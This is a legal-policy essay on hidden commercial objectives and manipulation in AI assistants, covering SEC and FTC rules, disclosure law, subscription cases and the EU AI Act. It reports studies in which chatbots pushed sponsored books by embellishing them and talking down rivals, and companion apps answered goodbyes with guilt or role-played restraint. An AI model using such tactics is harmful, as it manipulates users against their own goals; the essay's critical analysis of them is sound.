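In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule titled *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics by Broker-Dealers and Investment Advisers*. It applied to technology that predicts, guides or optimizes for investors' behavior. A firm would have had to identify where its use of such technology in dealing with investors took the firm's own interest into account. If the technology put that interest ahead of the investors', the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect rather than simply disclose it.

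As an illustration, imagine an app that ranks funds by the score

expected return to the investor + w × payment to the firm,

where both amounts are yearly percentages of the money invested, and w is the weight the firm gives to its own revenue. Fund A should return 6.0% and pays the firm nothing. Fund B should return 5.8% and pays the firm 0.5%. If w is zero, A ranks first. B overtakes it once w exceeds 0.4 (0.2 ÷ 0.5), and someone who then puts $100,000 into B loses about $200 a year.

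Under *Capital Gains*, an adviser would have to disclose the payment. Under the proposed rule, the firm would have had to stop the payment from biasing the ranking, most simply by setting w to zero. A language model trained on revenue has no single w for the firm to change, so the firm would have had to test whether the model's recommendations shifted toward the funds that pay.

Hester Peirce, one of the two commissioners who voted against the proposal, objected that it abandoned the SEC's usual reliance on disclosure and defined technology broadly enough to include spreadsheets. Industry groups argued that existing duties already covered harmful conflicts, and that the cost of reviewing every tool would discourage firms from offering useful ones. The criticism of the definition is persuasive, since a simple retirement calculator hardly needs a formal conflict review. The defense of disclosure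 is less persuasive, because an investor who reads that the firm "may receive payments" still can't tell whether those payments moved fund B from second place to first.

The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with more than a dozen others, and didn't issue a narrower version. Even the original covered only brokers and advisers, so a newsletter within the publisher's exclusion could have kept optimizing as before.

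### What the SEC said in 2026

In February 2026 Brian Daly, the director of the SEC's investment management division, suggested that a fund could offer investors an AI agent trained on its offering documents to answer questions about fees, conflicts and strategy. According to JD Supra, he announced no new rules but invited firms to approach the agency with ideas. Mondaq's *SEC Director Encourages AI Innovation and Industry Dialogue* lists questions he thought such an agent might raise, including whether it would count as marketing and whether it would have to register as an adviser. He also said that worries about liability were slowing AI adoption but "should not be insurmountable" (Orrick, 2026).

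In June, two members of Congress, Foster and Sherman (2026), asked the SEC in *Request for Information re Agentic Trading* to clarify when an AI agent or its developer would have to register as an adviser or broker. In October, the division's director told advisers not to wait for AI guidance, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). Firms therefore have to work out their position from the statute and cases such as *Lowe*.

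Registered advisers don't always tell clients much about AI either. Green (2026), in *RIAs flag AI risk in Form ADV more often than they admit*, reports on a study of 388 brochures in which advisers describe their business. Advisers disclosed that they used AI in about 23.7% of the brochures and warned about AI risks in 27.6%, so some clients can evidently read that AI is risky without learning whether their adviser uses it.

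### Beyond investments

Doctors and lawyers owe duties of loyalty too, because people tell them private facts and can't easily check their advice. Many people now use AI assistants the same way. US law puts no general duty of loyalty on the companies that run these assistants, but a court may find a relationship of trust in particular circumstances. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois thought that Park might have had such a relationship with his members, apart from the Advisers Act, because he was in touch with them daily, answered individual questions and charged a substantial fee. A paid AI assistant that someone consults every day has similar features.

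Balkin, whose later work with Ayres treats AI programs as risky agents, proposed a broader duty in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). He argued that the law should treat online companies such as Facebook and Google as "information fiduciaries" because they invite people's trust and know far more about their users than the users know about them. Their duties would be lighter than a doctor's. They could still sell advertising, but they couldn't use people's data against them, including to manipulate them.

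Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and the law professor David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that a company like Facebook makes money by holding users' attention and selling it to advertisers, so loyalty to users would conflict with its business and with the duties its directors owe to shareholders. They also feared that a vague duty would make such companies look respectable and draw lawmakers away from stronger measures, such as breaking up the companies or restricting targeted advertising.

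Balkin answered that directors must obey the law while they pursue profit, so a legal duty to users would come before the interests of shareholders. His reply addresses the corporate law objection but not the conflict in the business model. If a service depends on holding people's attention, a court would have to decide how much of the service's ordinary business is disloyal.

That difficulty is smaller for some AI assistants. A company that charges $20 a month for an assistant can recommend hotels loyally and still make a profit. If it also takes a 10% commission from certain hotels, those hotels are in the same position as fund B, and a duty of loyalty could require the assistant to ignore the commission when it ranks them. A free assistant that depends on advertising has the same problem as Facebook. A shop's own chatbot probably shouldn't owe this duty, because customers know it works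 for the shop and don't expect it to send them to a cheaper one.

The duty could reasonably extend to companies that offer a system as the user's own adviser on matters such as health or large purchases. Some companies would respond by calling the system a "guide" or an "information service", as newsletter companies call themselves publishers. Courts would need to look past the label and consider whether the system asks about users' circumstances, gives them individual recommendations and acts on their behalf.

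## Hidden objectives and the limits of disclosure

A duty of loyalty could require an assistant to ignore a hotel's commission. Most American law on paid recommendations is less demanding and lets people take money for a recommendation if they disclose it. That rule long predates AI, and in July 2026 the FTC proposed applying a broad version of it to AI systems. But an experiment from the same year suggests that disclosure may not help much when the recommendation comes from a persuasive chatbot.

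### Paid recommendations

Section 17(b) of the Securities Act of 1933 makes it illegal to publicize a security in return for payment from its issuer, an underwriter or a dealer without disclosing the payment and its amount. It covers articles, letters and investment services even if they don't offer the security for sale, so a newsletter exempt from the Advisers Act still has to comply. Even a careful, truthful article about a mining company breaks the law if the company secretly paid for it.

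Readers can't judge how strong an endorser's incentive was unless they know how much the endorser was paid. In 2022 the SEC charged Kim Kardashian over an Instagram post about a crypto token. The post included the tag "#AD" but didn't mention that she had received $250,000 for it. She paid $1.26 million to settle, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

For other products, the FTC's Endorsement Guides call for disclosure of a connection between an endorser and a seller if it might affect how much weight people give the endorsement and the audience wouldn't reasonably expect it. Payments, commissions and free products can count, but the endorser doesn't normally have to disclose the amount. Like the pricing guides, the Endorsement Guides are only advice about how the FTC interprets Section 5.

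Whether a chatbot's commercial ties need disclosing depends partly on what its audience expects. Visitors to a tent maker's website expect its chatbot to favor its own tents, so the company doesn't have to disclose that. People who ask a general-purpose assistant to recommend a tent probably don't expect a tent maker to have paid for the answer. Since 2023 the guides have also covered endorsers that only appear to be a person, group or institution, so a company couldn't easily avoid them by saying the endorser was software.

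A disclosure must be "clear and conspicuous", meaning hard for ordinary people to miss and easy for them to understand. Online, it should be unavoidable, so a link to another page isn't enough. A spoken claim needs a spoken disclosure, and nothing else in the message should contradict the disclosure. These requirements are harder to meet in a long conversation than in an Instagram post. A notice at the top of a chat may scroll out of sight before the assistant recommends anything, so the company would need to repeat it beside the recommendation.

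### The FTC's proposal

The older rules concern payment for a recommendation. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) deals with hidden objectives more generally. President Trump had ordered the agency to explain how state laws that require changes to AI outputs conflict with Section 5. The FTC says its commissioners voted 2-0 to seek comments, and the comment period closed on July 31. The Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August, and no final version seems to have followed. Even a final version would only describe how the FTC interprets existing law.

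The FTC's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. AI companies promise, through their marketing and the basic appeal of their products, that their systems aim for "the best output possible given technological and resource constraints".
2. Consumers therefore expect answers that serve their own goals.
3. A company breaks this promise if it steers its system, meaning that it designs or instructs the system to favor an objective other than the one its user set or would expect.
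4. The difference matters to people who are deciding whether to pay for the system or rely on it, so hiding it is likely to be deceptive.

For the first step, the FTC cites slogans such as Anthropic's description of its Claude model as "safe, accurate, and secure", according to the trade publication PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). The proposal's best-known example of steering is a company that secretly trains its model to alter facts to correct what its developers see as "historical injustices". Another is a company that makes its system avoid politically sensitive topics without telling users, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026).

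The FTC also argues that Section 5 overrides state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act, to the extent they force companies to deceive customers. Sayyed replies that a company could obey both by making the change the state requires and disclosing it. He seems to be right, since the FTC accepts disclosure as a cure.

A system isn't steering people deceptively when it balances ordinary goals such as brevity and clarity, writes fiction on request, or refuses to produce illegal content or help with cyberattacks. Honest errors caused by the technology's limits don't violate Section 5 either, but a company can still deceive people by understating how often its system makes them.

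The exception for honest error is hard to apply. The law firm ZwillGen points out in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) that developers choose how readily a model guesses instead of expressing uncertainty. Suppose a company learns that people use its assistant for longer when it always gives an answer. It trains the assistant to guess, and the share of wrong answers rises from 3% to 5%. The first three percentage points may reflect the limits of the technology, but the other two result from the company's effort to hold people's attention. Under the FTC's reasoning, the exception shouldn't cover those two points. An investigator couldn't tell from a single wrong answer whether the training to guess had caused it, so the case would depend on records of what the company trained the assistant to do. The extra misleading pitches that El and Zou counted after sales training raise the same problem.

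A company can avoid deception by telling users what its system prioritizes. A sentence in the terms of service isn't enough, and the FTC also doubts that a notice is adequate if it appears once and afterward only in fine print. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) advises companies to repeat the disclosure. The further a system departs from what users expect, the more prominent the notice has to be. For an assistant that earns hotel commissions, "Hotels pay us to rank them higher" might be enough if it appeared beside every ranking.

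### From ideology to commissions

Most of the proposal's examples are ideological, but its reasoning doesn't depend on ideology. A company's motive is irrelevant to deception, and Spencer Fane lists profit alongside politics and compliance with state law as motives the FTC would treat the same way. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, describes the proposal as covering "ideological or other objectives".

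Suppose a traveler asks a general-purpose assistant for the best hotel under $200 near the station. The assistant's maker has instructed it to favor hotels that pay a 10% commission, so it recommends one of those over a better hotel next door. All four steps apply. The maker offered help with the traveler's goal, the traveler expected it, the maker substituted its own goal, and the traveler paid for a worse room.

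This case is easier than most ideological ones because undisclosed payment for advice is already a familiar kind of deception, and a hotel's price and quality obviously matter to a guest. FTC staff warned search engines in 2002 and again in 2013 that failing to mark paid results clearly could be deceptive.

The FTC's reasoning also covers some objectives without a sponsor. Suppose a company trains an assistant to maximize the time people spend with it, and the assistant learns to give slightly incomplete answers so that users ask again. Nobody has paid for an endorsement, so the Endorsement Guides don't apply. But the users wanted a full answer, and the company designed a system that tends to withhold it. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) suggests that companies check whether their public statements about accuracy match "the objectives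 the model is designed to optimize". A company that follows this advice will have a written record of any mismatch.

This reasoning needs a limit, because every company wants its customers to come back, and customers know it. A company that makes its assistant pleasant to use so that people renew their subscriptions isn't deceiving them. The FTC would have a much stronger case if the company's objective made the answers worse for users.

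### Objections from deception law

Critics of the proposal say that the FTC hasn't proved what consumers expect. Sayyed objects that the FTC constructs a single promise for a whole industry out of several companies' marketing, whereas the 1983 policy requires it to find the promise in what each company communicated. Where the promise isn't obvious, the FTC needs surveys or similar evidence. The FTC also concedes that AI systems pursue several objectives at once and that consumers often expect this, which makes it harder to say which hidden objectives would surprise them.

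There is also little evidence that companies secretly train models to distort facts. Sayyed points out that the claim rests mainly on one news story about an employee's remarks.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research center that applies economics to legal policy, emphasizes the companies' own warnings. OpenAI states that "accuracy will never reach 100%", and Anthropic tells users to check answers independently before relying on them. ICLE doubts that a reasonable consumer who receives such warnings would expect perfect accuracy or neutrality.

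These are good objections to a general promise of the best possible answer. They are weaker against the narrower claim that people don't expect a hotel to have paid for the answer. The FTC could test that claim with an inexpensive survey. Warning people that answers may contain mistakes also doesn't tell them that the answers consistently favor a business that paid.

ICLE and Sayyed both regard much of the marketing as puffery, and ICLE doubts that a court would treat a slogan such as "truth-seeking AI companion" as material without a more specific assurance. But the FTC doesn't have to rely on slogans, because the setting alone can create an expectation, as with the nearly new car at close to list price. Someone who asks "Which of these is best for me?" and gets a direct answer will likewise assume that the answer addresses the question. Sayyed accepts that the FTC may sometimes presume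 what consumers believe in omission cases. The presumption would be weaker for a service that visibly carries advertising, since its users may already suspect that money affects the answers.

Sayyed's complaint about selectivity is harder to answer. The FTC's examples of improper objectives include "equity" and "left-wing ideology", but the FTC exempts safety refusals and cybersecurity limits in a footnote without analyzing what consumers expect. He argues that an undisclosed safety limit frustrates a user's request just as an undisclosed view about equity does. However, users can usually see a refusal and look elsewhere, whereas a slanted ranking looks like any other. This difference doesn't justify a system that silently leaves dangerous details out of an answer that appears complete.

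The best reply is to accept the objection and apply the rule to every hidden objective. Under the neutral version Sayyed proposes, the FTC would act only if it had evidence of a specific consumer expectation and the departure from that expectation was material. Hidden commissions could easily meet that test. A neutral rule would also reduce the constitutional risk of singling out one set of political views.

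ZwillGen makes the most technical objection, that the FTC compares outputs with a standard that doesn't exist. A model is accurate only to the extent that developers train it to be, so they don't start with a neutral, accurate model that they then distort. Some questions also have no best answer. ZwillGen asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All three named Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT added Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford. None of these answers is wrong. Models also tend to flatter users, so training a model to disagree more often steers it away from what users seem to want but may make it more accurate.

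This is a serious problem for a rule about accuracy, but a rule about hidden payment can avoid it. An investigator can run the same system with and without the commercial instruction and compare the results. If a hotel comes first in 180 of 1,000 identical requests without the instruction and in 460 with it, the instruction has changed about 280 recommendations. Each one might be defensible on its own, but the investigator doesn't have to decide which hotel is best. The comparison is harder when a company has trained the objective into the model, because an earlier version without that training may differ in other ways.

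ZwillGen would prefer the FTC to ask what a company claims about its system and whether it has evidence for those claims. That approach works well for a claim such as "95% accurate", but it does little about a company that makes no claims about its neutrality and doesn't disclose its commissions.

### Testing the label

Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment tested both the effect of a sales instruction and the law's usual remedy, disclosure. In January and February 2026, 2,012 participants in the United States chose from a catalog of 5,495 books. Those who used a chatbot talked to one of five leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The sponsored books were selected at random, so on average they should have been no better or worse than the rest.

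The first three versions of the shop were the search page, the chatbot that promoted sponsored books only by listing them first, and the chatbot with instructions to persuade. The fourth added a warning that the chatbot would promote some products and labeled each of those products "Sponsored". The fifth had no label, and its chatbot had instructions to hide what it was doing.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping their book after learning the truth |
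|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot, persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot, persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot, hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

For each participant, the detection score is the share of books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. Most participants scored zero. Only 22.3% of those who used the openly persuasive but unlabeled chatbot reported any bias, though those people usually identified the right books. The five models didn't differ significantly in persuasiveness.

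The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The reported margins of error allow for anything from a reduction of about 12 points to a slight increase. Even a 12-point reduction would leave nearly half of participants choosing a sponsored book, compared with 20% if they had picked at random. Salvi and colleagues recruited the labeled group about two weeks after the unlabeled one, which makes the comparison imperfect, but nothing suggests the two groups were very different.

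The labeled chatbot also sold more sponsored books than the one that hid its purpose. A seller that has to use a label may therefore do better by promoting products openly than by hiding the sales pitch. The labeled chatbot would raise far fewer problems under disclosure law, even though it redirected more people.

Salvi and colleagues then offered participants a choice between their book and a $1 bonus. Depending on the version of the shop, 30.3% to 38.7% kept the book, and the differences between versions were not significant. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the chatbots created genuine interest rather than superficial compliance. It may also be that few participants cared much about their book, since roughly two-thirds gave up one worth $7.40 on average for a dollar. The result still suggests that persuasion didn't make people less attached to the book they chose, so any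 harm in this shop was probably small.

Participants then learned which books were sponsored and could change their minds. In the persuasion groups, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. Learning how the chatbot had influenced them evidently changed some people's minds, but not most.

### How the chatbots persuaded people

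Little of the persuasion relied on false statements. When instructed to persuade, the chatbots used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for other books. They also connected sponsored books to the participant's tastes 65 points more often and cited their popularity 33 points more often. They fabricated details, such as an award or a higher rating, only 3 points more often for sponsored books.

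The chatbots also talked down unsponsored books. They attached caveats or warnings to these books 55 points more often than to sponsored ones, and were 42 points more likely to describe them flatly, giving no reason to read them. These two tactics had the strongest association with people choosing a sponsored book. The chatbots chose their own tactics, so the association doesn't prove that the tactics caused people's choices.

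Deception law can reach more of this conduct than the low rate of fabrication suggests. The chatbots were 43 percentage points more likely to embellish sponsored books with plausible claims about critical acclaim or cultural importance that the catalog didn't support. A seller needs evidence for such claims before making them, so many of these could violate Section 5 even if they were true. The dull descriptions of rival books are harder to challenge as deceptive, because a chatbot that calls a gripping thriller "a crime novel set in Boston" has said nothing false.

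A label on the sponsored book identifies who paid, but the shopper also needs to know that the chatbot is making the other books sound worse. In the labeled version, the chatbots occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, which would probably fail the "clear and conspicuous" standard because the sales pitch undermines the disclosure.

### What to require besides a label

The labels may have failed for one of two reasons, and the legal answer depends on which is correct. Participants may not have connected the word "Sponsored" with the chatbot's advice. In that case, the disclosure didn't correct the overall impression, and the FTC could call it inadequate under the existing standard. Or participants may have understood the label and not minded, since a sponsored novel can be as enjoyable as any other. In that case, nobody was deceived, and the remaining influence is ordinary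 advertising that works very well.

The debriefing partly supports the first explanation. People who had seen the labels changed their minds afterward about as often as those who hadn't, which suggests they learned something new. But the debriefing also described the study as research on manipulation, so people who already knew about the sponsorship may have changed their minds out of annoyance. The low detection score is inconclusive too, because someone can see that a book is sponsored without thinking the chatbot is biased.

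The study is a better guide to cheap, pleasant purchases than to important ones. Participants weren't spending their own money, every book cost $10 or less, and the researchers asked them not to look up the books online. People choosing a pension or a laptop would probably check more carefully, which would weaken the effect. The effect could also be stronger outside the study, because a real advertiser could match products to people's tastes instead of sponsoring books at random, and an assistant people have trusted for a year might persuade them more easily than a chatbot they have used for eleven minutes. A single session can't show whether people would learn to discount the advice.

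Salvi and colleagues suggest separating recommendations from commercial objectives, auditing the instructions that companies give their chatbots, or restricting some persuasive tactics. Their results support the first idea. When the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book in the same way, only 26.8% of participants chose a sponsored one. A rule could let companies sell placement in the list while barring the chatbot from promoting sponsored products in its descriptions. This would remove most of the influence and still leave some advertising revenue to pay for free assistants. Such a rule would resemble the SEC's withdrawn proposal, which would have required firms to neutralize certain conflicts of interest instead of just disclosing them. A regulator could check compliance by comparing how an assistant describes sponsored and unsponsored products.

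If lawmakers keep relying on labels, they should consider who chooses the wording. A seller that tests ten acceptable labels and keeps the one that loses the fewest orders will tend to end up with the label people notice least. Lawmakers could instead require evidence that the label works, for example that at least 80% of a random sample of users can say afterwards who paid for the recommendation. The seller would then have a reason to use the same tests to find a label people understand.

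## Pressure without a false statement

A seller can pressure customers without a hidden sponsor or a false claim. The furniture shop's assistant did this by repeatedly mentioning a real deadline, and the e-book chatbots did it by making rival books sound dull. To challenge such conduct under Section 5, the FTC usually has to show that it is unfair, which is harder than showing deception because the agency must prove harm and weigh it against any benefits.

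### The unfairness test

Congress wrote the unfairness test into the FTC Act in 1994 (15 U.S.C. 45(n)), after businesses had complained for years that the agency used the word "unfair" too freely. The test requires substantial injury, actual or likely, that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. The FTC may cite established public policy as supporting evidence, but not as its main reason.

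Substantial injury usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety. A small loss counts if enough people suffer it, so wrongly taking $15 from each of a million people is a substantial injury. Emotional harm ordinarily isn't enough under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, which Congress largely followed, so briefly making people feel guilty probably doesn't meet this first requirement, even if it happens to a million of them.

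People can reasonably avoid an injury if they can see it coming and have a practical way out. In most sales they can say no, which is the main reason ordinary persuasion is lawful. But the 1980 statement says that some techniques stop people from deciding effectively, and it mentions undue influence over very susceptible buyers, such as seriously ill cancer patients. That passage is the closest the test comes to a rule about manipulation.

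The third requirement concerns the benefits of the practice, not of the whole product. A shop that pressures people into buying good mattresses would have to show that customers gain something from the pressure itself.

Suppose a chatbot selling a $2,000 investing course learns that a customer's wife, who handled the couple's money, died last month. It tells him, truthfully, that many widowers struggle with their finances and that the course covers everything she used to do. He pays that night. If the course does little for him, losing the $2,000 is a substantial injury. The FTC could argue that he couldn't reasonably avoid it because the chatbot had tailored its pitch to his grief. The company would reply that he read an accurate description and could have waited a week. The FTC's argument is reasonable, but a court could easily side with the company.

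### Subscriptions

The FTC has had more success with subscriptions, where it can often rely on a more specific law. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), passed in 2010, covers online offers in which the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to keep paying. The seller must clearly disclose the important terms before taking billing details, get the customer's express informed consent, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The FTC doesn't have to prove injury or weigh benefits.

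Raging Bull sold most of its trading services as recurring subscriptions, each costing several hundred to several thousand dollars a year. According to the FTC, the cancellation instructions for some services sent customers from the subscriptions page to an FAQ, which sent them back to the subscriptions page and told them to write to customer service. Many who emailed were told to call, and some who called heard a recording telling them to email. Sometimes the renewal date passed in the meantime and the company charged them again.

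Those instructions could keep people paying without being false. The FTC challenged the cancellation process only under ROSCA, and its other counts alleged deception, not unfairness. In a 2022 settlement that the FTC valued at $2.425 million, the company and its owners agreed to provide an easy way to cancel and not to keep callers who wanted to cancel on hold for more than ten minutes.

The Amazon case was much larger. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023) accused Amazon of enrolling millions of people in Prime, its paid membership, without their consent. Shoppers heading to checkout saw a page with a prominent button that enrolled them and a much less conspicuous link to decline. Amazon called its cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about a long war. The FTC alleged that executives slowed or rejected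 changes that would have simplified cancellation, because those changes hurt the company's results.

Screenshots from February 2023, attached to the complaint, show what members saw when they asked to cancel. The first page summarized the benefits they had used, and the second offered a saving of $40.88 over 12 months if they paid annually. A third page suggested a pause or a reminder before it offered a button to end the membership. The saving was accurate (12 × $14.99 − $139 = $40.88), and a member might have been glad to learn of it. The problem was that Amazon made members go through each page to cancel.

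Only the first of the FTC's four counts against Amazon relied on unfairness. According to Subscription Insider, it alleged that Amazon charged people without their consent. The other three, including the only count about cancellation, relied on ROSCA. Charging people who haven't agreed to pay easily fits the unfairness test, since they lose money and can't avoid a charge they don't know about. This count doesn't establish that persistent but truthful persuasion is unfair.

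Amazon argued that the FTC's theory of "dark patterns" was unconstitutionally vague. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *FTC v. Amazon.com, Inc* case page summarizes a similar objection, that the agency was regulating through lawsuits without giving businesses fair notice. The objection has some force against the phrase "dark patterns", which covers everything from fake timers to badly placed links. It is weaker against ROSCA, which sets out what sellers must do, although its requirement for a "simple" way to stop recurring charges leaves room for argument.

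Judge John Chun rejected the vagueness argument in September 2025, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). He also held that Amazon had violated ROSCA by taking billing details before it disclosed Prime's terms. But *FTC Secures Key Pretrial Win In Amazon Prime Dark Patterns Lawsuit* (Morton, 2025) reports that he found competing evidence on whether cancellation was simple and left that question for trial.

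Amazon settled eight days later for a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that 35 million people were affected, so the refunds average about $43 each, or roughly three monthly payments, which is a small loss per person but a substantial one in total. The order also bars Amazon from using a button labeled "No, I don't want Free Shipping", which made refusing feel foolish. That term came from a settlement, so it doesn't make such buttons illegal for everyone else.

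Truth in Advertising counts 53 FTC actions under ROSCA since 2011, and 46 of them settled, so courts have had few chances to define what counts as a simple cancellation. The cases continue, and in June 2026 a court temporarily halted a group of 15 companies and eight people that sold fitness and self-help apps by subscription, according to Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Cracks Down on Alleged Quarter Billion Dollar Subscription Trap Enterprise* (2026).

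ROSCA should work well for AI. Suppose a company replaces its "cancel" button with a chatbot trained to keep subscribers. The chatbot asks why the customer is leaving, offers a discount, describes a feature they haven't tried, and asks whether they are sure. Every sentence may be true, but a customer who must refuse five offers before the chatbot cancels the subscription doesn't have a simple way to cancel. But ROSCA applies only to recurring online charges, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that uses the same pressure to sell a single purchase or just to keep someone talking.

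### The 2023 guidance

FTC staff took a broader view in a 2023 blog post about chatbots, writing that manipulation can be deceptive or unfair when it leads people to act "contrary to their intended goals". They were especially concerned about companies exploiting people's tendency to trust a machine that sounds neutral or friendly, including through chatbots that offer companionship.

The post has no withdrawal notice, but it never had the force of law, and the current commissioners don't have to follow it. The agency's proposal of July 2026 deals with hidden objectives, not emotional pressure. The staff also couldn't change the statute, which still requires a substantial injury that a person couldn't reasonably avoid, even if that person acted against their own goals. The phrase about goals is most useful for deciding which conduct deserves a closer look. Someone who wants to cancel and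 ends up with another year's subscription has plainly been diverted from a goal, but this is harder to say of someone who was only browsing.

### Abusive practices

US consumer finance law has a standard that seems better suited to manipulation. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bans "abusive" practices as well as unfair and deceptive ones. A company acts abusively if it materially interferes with people's ability to understand the terms of a financial product. It also acts abusively if it takes unreasonable advantage of:

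- their lack of understanding of the product's risks, costs or conditions
- their inability to protect their own interests
- their reasonable reliance on the company to act in their interests.

A regulator doesn't have to prove substantial injury or weigh it against benefits.

Suppose a company promises that its budgeting app will look after users' finances. A user tells the app's assistant that she is $200 short on rent and afraid of being evicted. The assistant recommends the company's own two-week cash advance and correctly states the $15 fee, equivalent to about 195% a year. It doesn't mention that her landlord might agree to wait. Under the unfairness test, the company would say that she knew the price and could have declined. Under the abusive standard, a regulator could argue that she reasonably relied on the app to act in her interests and that the company took advantage of that reliance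 to sell her an expensive loan.

The main enforcer, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, has dropped many cases since early 2025, but state attorneys general can also use the standard. A bigger limitation is that the standard covers only consumer financial products and services. Financial advice can qualify, but the Act leaves out genuine publications whose recommendations aren't tailored to individuals, in wording close to the publisher's exclusion. Most newsletters would therefore not be covered. Maryland's ban on abusive practices also applies outside finance, and other states could copy it.

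The standard also depends heavily on the word "unreasonable". Every seller takes some advantage of knowing more than the buyer, so courts would have to decide how much is unreasonable. They would probably start by asking whether the company had invited people's trust.

### The European ban

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique aims to materially distort people's behavior, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also cause them to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

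The ban has two advantages over US law. It covers manipulation as well as deception, so a regulator doesn't have to find a false statement. It also covers harmful effects as well as harmful aims, so a company can violate it without intending harm. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 also treat the ban as covering manipulative techniques that a system learned in training. This approach suits optimized AI systems better than any rule that requires someone to have chosen the tactic.

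But the thresholds exclude most sales pressure. A chatbot that talks someone into buying a $10 novel has probably changed their decision without doing them significant harm. According to the Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, aren't in themselves harmful manipulation. Courts have had little opportunity to decide how much impairment is "appreciable" or how much harm is "significant".

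### Companion apps that won't say goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants. Most make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so they gain when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how these apps respond when a user tries to leave.

The researchers collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each of six popular apps. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user, chatting for four exchanges and then sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. They judged 37.4% of the replies from five of the apps manipulative, with rates ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. They found no manipulative replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, and including it lowers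 the overall rate to 31%.

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect by having 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies modeled on the apps. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these replies and rated from 0 to 100 how much the company deserved to be sued.

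| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time spent after the reply | Deserves to be sued (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 17 |
| Fear of missing out ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 17 |
| Restraint (the chatbot grabs the user's arm in role-play) | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 37 |
| Pressure to answer | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 20 |
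| "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 16 |
| Neglect ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 31 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. Curiosity explained much of the fear-of-missing-out reply's effect, and anger helped explain why people sent more messages after the other manipulative replies. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the increase. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three-quarters of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave.

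Some of the extra time probably reflects ordinary manners. The neutral farewell gave people nothing to answer, whereas "one more thing" invites a reply. A harmless question, such as whether the user wanted to talk tomorrow, might also have kept them talking for half a minute, but the experiment didn't test one. The participants also said goodbye because the study told them to, not because they had somewhere to be. The results are good evidence that a last-minute hook keeps people talking, but they don't measure lasting harm. They also don't show whether the companies designed these replies or their models picked them up in training.

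In the last column of the table, the reply that kept people talking longest was no more likely than a neutral farewell to make them think the company deserved to be sued. In the same experiment, it also didn't make them more inclined to quit the app or warn others about it. This should worry regulators, because an agency that chooses its cases from consumer complaints would hear about the grabbed-arm reply and miss the most effective one.

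### The goodbye under each standard

Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot to maximize the time users spend with it, and the chatbot learns to answer every goodbye with "one more thing". Deception law would do little to stop this. The phrase implies that something worth hearing will follow, and the chatbot can always produce something, so the implication is hard to prove false. "I need you" is false when software says it, but many users of a role-play app would take it as part of the fiction.

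The injury requirement of the unfairness test would be hard to meet. Participants stayed 82 seconds longer after the reply than after the neutral farewell. If the effect were the same every day, which nobody has shown, a user would lose about eight hours a year (82 × 365 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 8.3). Across a million users that is a great deal of time, but the FTC has usually counted financial losses and harm to health as injury. The company could also argue that users can avoid the delay by closing the app. The FTC has a better case on benefits. Companion apps may relieve loneliness, but Flourish operated without manipulative goodbyes, and in the experiments the hook didn't make people expect to enjoy the conversation more.

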